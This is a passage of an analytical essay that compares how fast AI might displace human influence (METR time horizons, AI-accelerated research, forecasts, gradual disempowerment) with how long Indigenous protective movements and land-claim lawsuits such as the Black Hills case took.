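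AI has progressed faster than some professional forecasters expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best system would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She estimates that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

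That growth rate is more certain than the time horizon estimated for any single model. The range of plausible values for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR has few very long tasks and has to guess how long some of them take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A system therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Today's best systems passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so this effect does not explain their recent progress.

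The larger doubt is how well the tasks represent most jobs. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that software is only one field. METR accepts much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals. Its estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also for people new to the project, and someone who already knew the work would be quicker.

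METR tried to fill part of this gap in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented results from newer models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but AI did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. AI was also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train their systems largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard when nobody can tell for months whether a decision was right.

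Records from inside AI companies are closer to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update, from November, estimates how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) complete research tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

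In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses similar data to argue against a fast transition. He calculates that, at 80% success, AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google, while estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. The gap matters for human influence because people still need to check a system that fails one time in five on a quarter-hour task. It matters less for the speed of a transition, because a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or twenty months at the pace of METR's chart. Naam's stronger claim is that the length of tasks AI can handle in real-world use is also growing much more slowly than the chart shows. He may be right, but he has only a few months of data, and researchers tend to hand over harder tasks as their tools improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

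AI capabilities have also grown fast and fairly steadily on broader tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026, scored 167. Epoch AI estimates that scores have recently risen by about 14 points a year. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, which would give nearly three doublings a year. This agrees with METR's doubling time of four months, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because the rule was fitted to models that METR had tested.

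### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The fast transition requires AI to accelerate its own development, so evidence on whether it does is more relevant than any test score. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the index.

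In November, METR followed with an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

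This estimate is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from every developer, so Anthropic may have been catching up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the gain.

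Anthropic employees gave a much higher figure. Those using its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, a programmer working 12 times faster would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for colleagues to decide what to try next. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

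A doubling is about what one would expect early in Forethought's loop, while people still run the research and AI mostly assists them, but it would also fit a speed-up that levels off. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### When forecasters expect it

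The most influential fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who also wrote about the conquistadors. In it, AI outperforms the best programmers in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than people in every field around the end of that year. The group has since revised its dates. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

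Commentators looking at the same year disagree about how accurate the scenario has been. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the speed-up at Anthropic has come several months earlier than the scenario predicted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both claims can be true, because AI can speed up a company's research considerably while failing at most long tasks. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation extends a steep curve from a few months of data, so even a modest flattening would make those dates much later.

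Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. In July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one, which has to pass a long adversarial conversation test and assemble a model car, among other things. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records for AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a demanding standard, and the dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

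Some of the twenty-year spread comes from these definitions and some from disagreement. More importantly for the comparison with Indigenous history, almost all of these forecasts predict when AI will arrive. An arrival date mainly affects $H$, the head start people could have if they began protecting themselves now, and is little help in estimating $L$, the time the loss would take. Whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2050, it could transform the economy in three years or in thirty. Forecasts of duration, such as Davidson's three years, are much rarer and usually describe what AI could do if everyone adopted it at once.

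### How widely people use it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would reach half of all firms in about 2031. New technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, and AI might spread faster as it improves, but this level of use is far from a fast transition. The survey also counts a shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot the same as a bank that lets AI approve loans, so it doesn't measure how much work or authority firms have handed over to AI.

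OpenAI's median researcher, by contrast, used about $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up 62% in one month, and the heaviest-using tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 a day. AI companies also work with models they have not released. The three models behind the recent acceleration at Anthropic finished training between July and October, before the public had access to any of them.

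AI use therefore spreads at different speeds in different places. If AI displaces people from decisions, this will probably appear first in AI companies, and everyone else might get a shorter warning than the Lakota had. But people would first have to find out what was happening inside those companies, which have commercial reasons to keep it private, as the redactions at Anthropic show.

### How much influence people have lost

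Nobody keeps a comparable record of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues say it is hard to measure partly because there is no outside reference point for how well an economy or a state serves people. They suggest tracking several proxies, including AI's share of national income as distinct from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount of money it spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed material people still create and how many people have close relationships with AI systems.

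Most of these figures do not exist yet. The nearest available one, labour's share of US national income, has barely changed in over a century. A sharp fall would be a serious warning, but a stable share would be only partly reassuring, because an official can keep her salary while approving whatever an AI system recommends.

Kulveit and colleagues do not commit to a time span for gradual disempowerment. The 5 to 10 years mentioned earlier is Todd's estimate as a reader of their paper. The paper's argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in most roles, whatever the pace, so it would apply to a transition of ten years or of fifty. This makes the argument harder to refute by pointing to slow adoption, but it also means the argument cannot supply $L$.

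People could lose influence before AI takes over their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training people, and people stop learning skills, for work they expect AI to take over. This weakens the human alternative before AI has replaced anyone. Ministers might likewise come to rely on AI for advice on what the law is and how to change it, years before AI runs their departments.

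Influence could also last longer than jobs. People would keep their votes and their shares in companies after AI had taken over most of the work. Laws can also require a human signature on a decision, though this protects people only if the signer can refuse. Such rules usually change more slowly than technology does. If that holds for AI, even a fast transition might leave people years to use their remaining powers.

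Warning signs may be misleading during the transition. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple economic model in which AI takes over every task within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Voters who judged the danger by their pay would have little reason to act while wages were rising, which is when acting would be easiest.

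## How long protective movements took to form and succeed

In the United States, 88 years passed between the Dawes Act of 1887, which broke up land that tribes held in common, and the Indian Self-Determination Act of 1975, which let tribes take over many federal services on their reservations. Native Americans organised politically for most of that time. A movement usually had to come before the other two protective processes, because someone had to persuade Congress to open the courts to tribes or persuade a government to negotiate.

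A movement does not have to take 88 years. Native Americans spent part of that time gaining things that people facing AI already have, and another part fighting policies that undid earlier gains.

### What had to exist first

Protective movements needed people, and Native populations recovered slowly. The US census counted about 237,000 Native Americans in 1900, its lowest figure, and about 790,000 in 1970, although some of the later growth came from a 1960 change that let people state their own race. In New Zealand, the Māori population fell to about 42,000 in 1896 and did not return to roughly 100,000 until the 1940s. Families living through epidemics and hunger had little time for politics, and officials who expected Native peoples to die out saw little reason to bargain with them.

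Leaders also had to know the dominant society's language and law. The Carlisle boarding school in Pennsylvania opened in 1879 to turn Native children into English-speaking Americans and cut their ties to their own peoples. Schools like it also brought together children from dozens of nations and gave them a common language, which some of them later used against the government. Thomas Sloan and Hiram Chase, both from the Omaha reservation in Nebraska, were teenagers when reservation authorities locked them up for protesting. They later founded the first Native American law firm, and by 1911 both were prominent in a national rights organisation.

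Education was not enough without political power. By 1830 the Cherokees had a written constitution, a newspaper in two languages and leaders who argued fluently in English. They also had allies in Congress, and the House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act by only 102 votes to 97, but they still lost their land.

Outside allies could also do harm. White reformers in Philadelphia founded the Indian Rights Association in 1882, and it soon had great influence in Washington. But it wanted the "complete civilization" of Native people and supported dividing their land. A strong group of outsiders who wanted tribes to keep their land and govern themselves formed only in the 1920s, around the social worker John Collier.

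| What the movement needed | Period used for the estimate | Years |
|---|---|---|
| A recovering population | From the low of 1900 to 1950, when it had grown by nearly half | 50 |
| Leaders schooled in English and US law | From the opening of Carlisle in 1879 to the first national organisation in 1911 | 32 |
| Allies who supported tribal government | From the Indian Rights Association in 1882 to Collier's group in 1923 | 41 |
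| A lasting organisation across peoples | 1911 to 1944 | 33 |
| A change in public and official opinion | From the worst point of federal policy in 1953 to a president's rejection of it in 1970 | 17 |

These periods overlap, so they cannot be added together. Most of the dates could reasonably be five or ten years earlier or later.

### The American movement, 1911 to 1975

The Society of American Indians held its first conference in Columbus, Ohio, in 1911. Most of its leaders were professionals such as lawyers, doctors, ministers and officials. They campaigned for citizenship and for tribes to be able to sue the federal government without a special act of Congress for each case. They disagreed about whether to abolish the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that ran the reservations, and one founder, Charles Dagenett, was a senior official there. The Society dissolved in 1923. Congress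 made all Native Americans citizens in 1924, but some states kept them from voting until 1948 or later.

In 1926 the Yankton Sioux writer Zitkála-Šá and her husband, Raymond Bonnin, founded the National Council of American Indians to lobby Congress. One of the first bills they opposed would have let the government jail Native people for six months without trial or court review. The council depended on the couple and ended when Zitkála-Šá died in 1938.

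The movement's first large gain came when an ally took office. President Franklin Roosevelt put Collier in charge of the Bureau in 1933, and Congress passed the Indian Reorganization Act in June 1934. The act stopped the division of tribal land, offered tribes credit and gave them a way to set up their own governments. The final Senate bill became law 27 days after it was introduced. By then tribes had lost about 90 million acres, nearly two-thirds of what they held in 1887, and the act returned little of it. Federal officials could also still veto many of the new governments' decisions. The Navajo, who had the largest reservation, narrowly voted to stay out.

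In 1944, delegates from about 50 tribes met in Denver and founded the National Congress of American Indians, which still exists. Some of the delegates had worked in Collier's Bureau, and others held office in tribal governments.

Nine years later the federal government reversed course. In a resolution of 1 August 1953, Congress declared that federal supervision of tribes should end as soon as possible, a policy known as termination. A terminated tribe lost federal recognition of its government, federal protection for its land, and federal services. Over the next decade or so, Congress terminated more than 100 tribes and bands, 61 of them in one 1954 act covering western Oregon. Officials chose some tribes for early termination because they had adequate resources and had adopted much of the surrounding culture. One was the Klamath of Oregon, who owned valuable timber.

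The National Congress of American Indians called an emergency conference in Washington in 1954, and in 1958 the Secretary of the Interior promised not to terminate a tribe without its consent. The editor who introduces Nixon's *Special Message on Indian Affairs* (1970) credits President Kennedy with ending the termination policy, but adds that neither he nor President Johnson replaced it with a coherent one. This is slightly unfair to Johnson, who proposed self-determination as the goal of federal policy in March 1968.

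Undoing termination took far longer than imposing it. Congress restored the Menominee of Wisconsin in 1973, 19 years after voting to terminate them. It restored the Klamath in 1986 without returning their reservation, and the Alabama-Coushatta of Texas in 1987, after 33 years. In California, the government terminated 46 small reservations called rancherias. More than 30 have regained recognition, and at least five are still trying.

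During the termination years, the government also encouraged Native people to move to cities, where members of many nations met and organised. In November 1969 a group of fewer than 100 Native Americans, many of them students, landed on and claimed Alcatraz, a disused prison island in San Francisco Bay, which activists held for 19 months. In July 1970 President Nixon asked Congress to reject termination and let tribes run federal programmes themselves. That December, Congress returned the sacred Blue Lake to Taos Pueblo in New Mexico, 64 years after the government had put it in a national forest.

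The Self-Determination Act took another four years. Activists occupied the Bureau's headquarters in 1972 and the village of Wounded Knee, South Dakota, in 1973. President Ford signed the act in January 1975. It let tribes contract with the government to run their own schools and clinics, although Congress still set the budget and officials could refuse a contract.

### The UN Declaration, 1977 to 2007

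Indigenous peoples also took their case abroad. In 1923 Deskaheh, a Cayuga leader from Canada, travelled to Geneva to ask the League of Nations for a hearing, but it never gave him one. In 1977 the International Indian Treaty Council, a group based in the United States, organised a conference at the UN in Geneva with Mapuche leaders exiled from Chile. The UN set up a Working Group on Indigenous Populations in 1982. The Greek lawyer Erica-Irene Daes chaired it from 1984 to 2001 and wrote much of the first draft of a declaration of rights.

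The working group, where Indigenous delegates could speak freely, finished its draft in 1993. Governments then negotiated over it for 13 years. They objected most to self-determination and to rights over land and resources, and by 2004 they had provisionally agreed on only two of its 45 articles. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples on 13 September 2007 by 143 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four had endorsed it by the end of 2010.

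The Declaration took 25 years from the first meeting of the working group and 30 from the Geneva conference, and it isn't legally binding. The states with the most land at stake opposed it longest. Faster drafting would have saved some time, but probably not the years that governments spent resisting the content.

### Whether opinion has to wait for a new generation

People facing AI already have numbers, schooling and organisations, so their slowest step might be changing public opinion. If adults rarely change their views, public opinion changes mainly as older people die and younger people with different views replace them, a process social scientists call cohort replacement. A movement that depended on it would need decades.

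There is good evidence that most opinions change slowly. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, examined 483 questions that the General Social Survey, a large national survey, had asked Americans repeatedly since the 1970s. Answers to the median question moved by about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked at individuals. They used 183 questions that the survey had put to the same people three times over four years, and asked whether a changed answer lasted. Their model predicts a person's third answer from the first two, $y_1$ and $y_2$:

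$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,[\varphi\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\, y_1]$$

If people really change their minds, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does, and $\varphi$ should approach 1. If they only waver around a fixed view, both answers predict it equally well and $\varphi$ is 0.5. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether a woman pregnant by rape should be able to get a legal abortion. If they were only wavering, about 129 would have kept the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good.

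About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. A 2021 follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used a different statistical model to test each question separately in three groups of respondents, 536 cases in all. Settled views fitted best in 71% of cases and lasting change in 16%. Vaisey and Kiley concluded that lasting change seems confined to major public events. The follow-up is a useful check on the earlier method, but it uses the same data.

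Four years is also a short time to see someone change. According to *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), studies that follow people for longer increasingly find changes after major life transitions. Kiley and Vaisey attribute recent growth in support for legalising marijuana mainly to cohort replacement, yet by Rosenfeld's measure that support has grown about as fast since 1988 as support for same-sex marriage. It is hard to see how cohort replacement alone could raise support that quickly, so Kiley and Vaisey's method probably misses some slow but lasting changes in people's views.

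### The exception of same-sex marriage

Same-sex marriage shows that public opinion can change much faster. In 1988, 11.6% of Americans in the General Social Survey thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry. In 2016, 59.2% did, the largest rise Rosenfeld found on any question. Burge (2019), who counts the answers slightly differently, puts support at two-thirds in 2018.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, estimated how much of the change came from each cause. They used an older question, whether sexual relations between adults of the same sex are wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Their method divides the rise into two parts:

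$$\text{change} \approx b_{\text{year}}\,(t_2 - t_1) + b_{\text{birth}}\,(\bar{c}_2 - \bar{c}_1)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the first and last survey years, and $\bar{c}_1$ and $\bar{c}_2$ are the average birth years of respondents in those years. The coefficients $b$ give the change in acceptance per survey year and per birth year. The first part is mostly people changing their minds, and the second is mostly cohort replacement, though the method cannot fully separate either from the effects of ageing.

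People changing their minds accounts for 57.9% of the rise over the whole period, and cohort replacement for 37.0%. (The paper gives the total rise in one place as 37 points, but its percentages fit only a rise of about 47.) Before 1991, younger people were more accepting, but everyone became less accepting with age, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Between 2002 and 2018, changed minds added 21 points, while cohort replacement added about 8, or half a point a year. At that rate, replacement alone would take about 75 years to raise acceptance from 12% to 50%.

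Other writers agree that generational replacement was too slow to explain the shift. The Society Pages, a sociology site, cites Pew polls in which support for same-sex marriage rose from 34% in 2003 to 49% in 2013. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* argues that replacement usually drives changes in public opinion, but accepts that in this case people changing their minds added to the effect.

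Rosenfeld suggests that so many people changed their minds because political leaders set an example and because more people knew someone who was gay. The share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% to 66.1% between 1991 and 1993, around the time Bill Clinton became the first major presidential nominee to speak warmly of gay people. The share who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6% in 1985 to 67% in 2008, and support for same-sex marriage followed the same curve about 17 years later. The timing doesn't prove either explanation, but money doesn't explain the change, because in the early 1990s the main groups opposing gay rights had more than ten times the income of those supporting them.

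Native Americans had less opportunity to win people over in this way. They made up about 0.4% of the US population in 1970, and many lived far from most voters. Same-sex marriage also didn't require its opponents to give up property, as returning land or power requires of those who hold it. Limits on AI would be closer to the land case, because the firms and governments that gain from AI would lose some of those gains. Fast changes can partly reverse. Downey (2023) discusses a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who called same-sex relations morally acceptable fell after two decades of growth.

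### Were the five years after Alcatraz fast?

Only five years passed between the landing on Alcatraz and the Self-Determination Act. The Nixon Foundation (2020) traces the act to Nixon's message of 1970, which appears to have set the legislation in motion. But several hundred people from dozens of tribes had called for an end to termination at a conference in Chicago in 1961, tribes had been running anti-poverty programmes with direct federal grants since the mid-1960s, and Nixon had rejected termination as a candidate in 1968. The occupation drew national attention to demands that organised tribes had been making for years, and it probably brought the act forward. A similar occupation in 1930 probably would not have produced the same law, when no lasting national organisation existed to press for one and few tribal governments were ready to run a clinic.

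The same is true of same-sex marriage. Gay Americans founded a lasting rights organisation in 1950, and a couple in Minnesota sued for the right to marry in 1970. The Supreme Court granted that right nationwide in 2015, 45 years after the couple sued and 23 years after public opinion began to turn.

These cases suggest that a prepared movement can win a law in about five years, that opinion can turn within a generation, and that a movement starting from very little takes longer than either. In the terms used earlier, protection comes in time only if $P \le H + L$. If $P$ is 23 years, people would need to start 13 years before a decade-long transition and 20 years before a three-year one. If $P$ is five years, they could start at the same time as a decade-long transition and finish halfway through it, but they would need to start two years before a three-year one.

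The five-year figure assumes that people have already agreed on what to ask for. Opposition to AI in general would not be enough, just as opposing termination did not give Congress a plan for how a tribe should run a school. The Society of American Indians had able leaders and specific demands, but it dissolved before Congress had fully granted either citizenship or the right to sue.

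## How long court cases took

Indigenous peoples usually waited much longer to get into court than they spent there. In five well-known claims from the United States, Canada and Australia, the lawsuit began 46 to 143 years after the loss. Three of the lawsuits then took 9 to 23 years. One, over the Black Hills of South Dakota, took 57 years, and one in British Columbia is under appeal. How far this applies to people facing AI depends largely on why the claimants sued so late. In the United States and Canada, much of the reason was that governments had made suing difficult or illegal.

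A claim goes through roughly six stages. The claimants need a court that will hear them, money for lawyers, and evidence of what they held and how they lost it. The case then goes to trial and usually to appeal, and after that someone has to carry out the judgment. A ruling at any point can send the case back several stages.

### Permission to sue

Under a rule called sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. In 1855 the US Congress created the Court of Claims to hear money claims against the federal government, and some tribes filed there. In 1863, before the court had decided any of those claims, Congress barred it from hearing new claims arising from Indian treaties. Since the United States had acquired most tribal land by treaty, the ban covered most of the tribes' complaints.

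From then on, a tribe needed its own act of Congress to sue. The Indian Claims Commission's *Final Report* (1978) dates the first to 1881, for the Choctaws, whose grievances were by then about fifty years old. Tribes filed 39 claims in the 42 years before Congress made all Native Americans citizens, and another 37 in the three years after. By 1946 they had filed nearly 200 and won money in 29. The court dismissed most of the others on technicalities, as the National Archives' *Record Group 123* also notes. Each act limited what the court could consider, so a tribe might lobby for years to get one and then lose because it was worded too narrowly.

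In 1946 Congress set up the Indian Claims Commission, a special tribunal for tribes' old grievances, and opened the Court of Claims to tribes for later ones. The Commission could hear claims that the government had paid an unconscionably low price or had not dealt fairly, even if it had broken no ordinary law. Almost all of the 176 known tribes and bands filed within the five years allowed, often over events from the previous century, which is good evidence that the law had kept them from suing earlier.

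In the 1920s the Allied Tribes of British Columbia wanted to take their land claim to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for Canadian cases. Shortly before a parliamentary committee rejected the claim, Canada's Parliament passed *An Act to amend the Indian Act* (1927), which made it a crime to collect money from Indians for a band's claim without written consent from the Superintendent General of Indian Affairs. The penalty was a fine of $50 to $200 or up to two months in prison. The provision did not mention lawyers, but a lawyer who charged a band for work on its claim was collecting money for it. The Allied Tribes dissolved, according to the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs' page *Indian Act prohibits raising money or hiring lawyers to pursue land claims*.

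*An Unwarranted Restraint* (Swiffen, Cherry and colleagues, 2026) uses government archives to study how officials applied the ban. The deputy minister of justice advised that it covered preparatory steps such as gathering evidence. Applicants had to disclose their legal grounds and documents to the department responsible for their affairs. The Superintendent General could then stop the case by refusing consent, without giving a reason or facing an appeal.

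Swiffen and colleagues have found only two cases in which officials laid charges, and one conviction. In 1935 a senior official worried that a judge might think the section restrained Indians unfairly. Officials used it more to justify investigating and intimidating leaders than to prosecute them. The ban's effect is hard to measure because no archive records how many claims people never began.

Parliament repealed the ban in 1951, but claims did not follow at once. After 24 years in which organising a claim had been risky, bands had to find money, lawyers and a legal argument that a court might accept. The Nisga'a of northern British Columbia did not file the Calder case until 1967. That case later pushed Canada into negotiating modern treaties.

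### Money, evidence and trial

American tribes had similar trouble after 1946. They could choose their own lawyers, but only with the approval of the Secretary of the Interior, a member of the government they were suing. Many tribes struggled to find a lawyer at all, and some lawyers seem to have waited to see how the Indian Claims Commission decided its early cases. Tribes filed twice as many claims in the last six weeks of the filing period as in the previous four and a half years. By the end of 1951 the Commission had about 600 cases and had decided 26.

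Congress had hoped the Commission would finish in about ten years. It ran for 32, and when it closed in 1978 it handed 170 unfinished cases to the Court of Claims. A typical land claim needed three rulings. The tribe first had to prove which land it had occupied exclusively. The Commission then decided what the land had been worth and whether the government had paid too little. Finally, the government could ask to deduct money it had spent on the tribe. Preparing the valuation alone took two years or more, and an appeal added eight months to three years.

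Some of this effort achieved little. In a 1957 case brought by the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache, the government asked to deduct $2 million. The Commission first allowed $400,000, but after a rehearing it allowed no deduction.

Delay also makes a claim harder to prove. In British Columbia, a First Nation that claims Aboriginal title, a right to land based on its use before colonisation, has to show that it occupied the land in 1846, when Britain asserted sovereignty there, and nobody alive can testify to that. The Nuchatlaht, who claim 201 square kilometres of Nootka Island, pointed to thousands of trees from which people had stripped bark. The trial judge gave this little weight, partly because experts had not dated most of the trees to before 1846, and he recognised title to only 11 square kilometres. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuchatlaht looks ahead after winning land title, but province wants to appeal*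 (2026) reports that the province's Court of Appeal recognised title to the whole area in April 2026, nine years into the case. The province has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal.

The longest trial in Canadian history, the Cowichan case, was also over Aboriginal title. It took 513 days of evidence and argument, involved 86 lawyers and ended in an 863-page judgment (Hickling 2026, *Case Comment*). AI-assisted legal work might reduce that burden. Suing within a few years of a loss would also reduce it, because claimants would still have witnesses and complete records.

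### The Black Hills, 1877 to 1980

In 1868 the United States promised the Lakota, whom the court records call the Sioux, that a reservation covering about half of what is now South Dakota would remain theirs. The treaty required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men before any part of it could change hands. In 1874 an army expedition reported gold in the Black Hills. According to the Supreme Court's later opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the army at first kept miners out, but in November 1875 President Grant secretly ordered it to stop doing so. The government offered $6 million for the Hills, and Lakota leaders refused to sell for less than $70 million.

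War broke out in 1876. That August, after the Lakota and their allies defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn, Congress cut off food to people on the reservation, who had come to depend on it, until they gave up the Black Hills. A federal commission brought a prepared agreement, and only about 10% of the adult men signed it. Congress still made it law on 28 February 1877, taking more than 7 million acres.

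| Period | Years | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1877–1920 | 43 | No court could hear it, and the Lakota lobbied Congress for permission to sue |
| 1920–1923 | 3 | They obtained permission and prepared a petition |
| 1923–1942 | 19 | The Court of Claims considered the petition and dismissed it |
| 1942–1950 | 8 | They had no case open; Congress created the Indian Claims Commission in 1946 |
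| 1950–1958 | 8 | The Commission ruled against them, then agreed to reopen the case because their former lawyer had failed to present enough evidence |
| 1958–1974 | 16 | The two sides argued over procedure for ten years, and the Commission then took six to rule for the Lakota |
| 1974–1980 | 6 | The government argued that the 1942 dismissal had settled the matter, until the Supreme Court ruled for the Lakota |

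The 1942 dismissal caused much of the later delay. The Court of Claims said the 1920 act did not authorise it to consider whether the payment for the Hills had been adequate, and that the Lakota had only a moral claim. When the Commission ruled in their favour in 1974, the government appealed, arguing that the Lakota could not bring the same case twice. The Court of Claims agreed, although it wrote that a more "ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history.

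Congress had to pass three acts, in 1920, 1946 and 1978, before a court could decide the question. A fourth act, in 1974, stopped the government from claiming that the food it had handed out counted as payment for the land. Rules on who could sue and over what account for 76 of the 103 years, if the first, third, fourth and last periods in the table are counted as delay caused by those rules.

That figure is open to argument. In his 1980 dissent, Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the 1942 court had fully considered and rejected the claim, and that Congress should not have ordered a retrial. On his view, the 19 years were simply the length of an ordinary lawsuit that the Lakota lost. Even with wider powers, the court might have needed many of those years. But the 43 years before 1920 are not in dispute, nor is the Lakota's wish to sue during them.

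The last six years of argument were about interest. The Commission valued the Black Hills at $17.1 million in 1877 prices. If the government had merely dealt unfairly, it owed roughly that sum. If it had taken property without the just compensation that the Constitution requires, it also owed 5% simple interest for every year since:

$$\$17.1\text{ million} \times (1 + 0.05 \times 103) \approx \$105\text{ million}.$$

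The Supreme Court ruled in June 1980 that the government had taken property and owed the interest. The Lakota and related nations refused the money. They wanted land, which the Commission had no power to return, as the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center explains. Mario Gonzalez, a lawyer for the Oglala Sioux Tribe, went to court to stop the payment.

The Lakota won their judgment after 103 years, but it returned none of the land, and the Interior Department still holds the award in trust. Nauman, in *Black Hills still not for sale*, puts the original sum at $102 million and reports speculation that it has earned more than $1 billion in interest. Jace Weaver's introduction to an edition of the opinions in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* gives the total as more than $2 billion. The balance is confidential, and in 2025 the Oglala asked the department to keep it that way, partly because they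 feared that publishing it would bring pressure to pay the money out. Their president, Frank Star Comes Out, said the tribes would never sell the Hills but would probably be open to talks about other ways to settle the claim.

### Five claims compared

The table below separates the years before filing from the years in court. Final judgment means the last decision on whether the claimants were right, since disputes over the remedy often continued afterward.

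| Claim | Loss | Filed | Final judgment | Years before filing | Years in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hills, South Dakota | 1877 | 1923 | 1980 | 46 | 57, including 8 with no case open |
| Boldt decision, Washington State | c. 1889 | 1970 | 1979 | 81 | 9 |
| *Mabo*, Queensland | 1879 | 1982 | 1992 | 103 | 10 |
| *Ontario v. Restoule* | 1875 | 2001 | 2024 | 126 | 23 |
| *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada*, British Columbia | 1871 | 2014 | None yet; trial judgment in 2025, under appeal | 143 | 11 to the trial judgment |

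**The Boldt decision** concerned tribal fishing rights in western Washington. In treaties signed between 1854 and 1856, tribes there gave up land but kept the right to fish in their usual places alongside settlers. After becoming a state in 1889, Washington increasingly restricted tribal fishing, so the start date is approximate. Tribes won some court cases, including one in the Supreme Court in 1905, but the restrictions continued.

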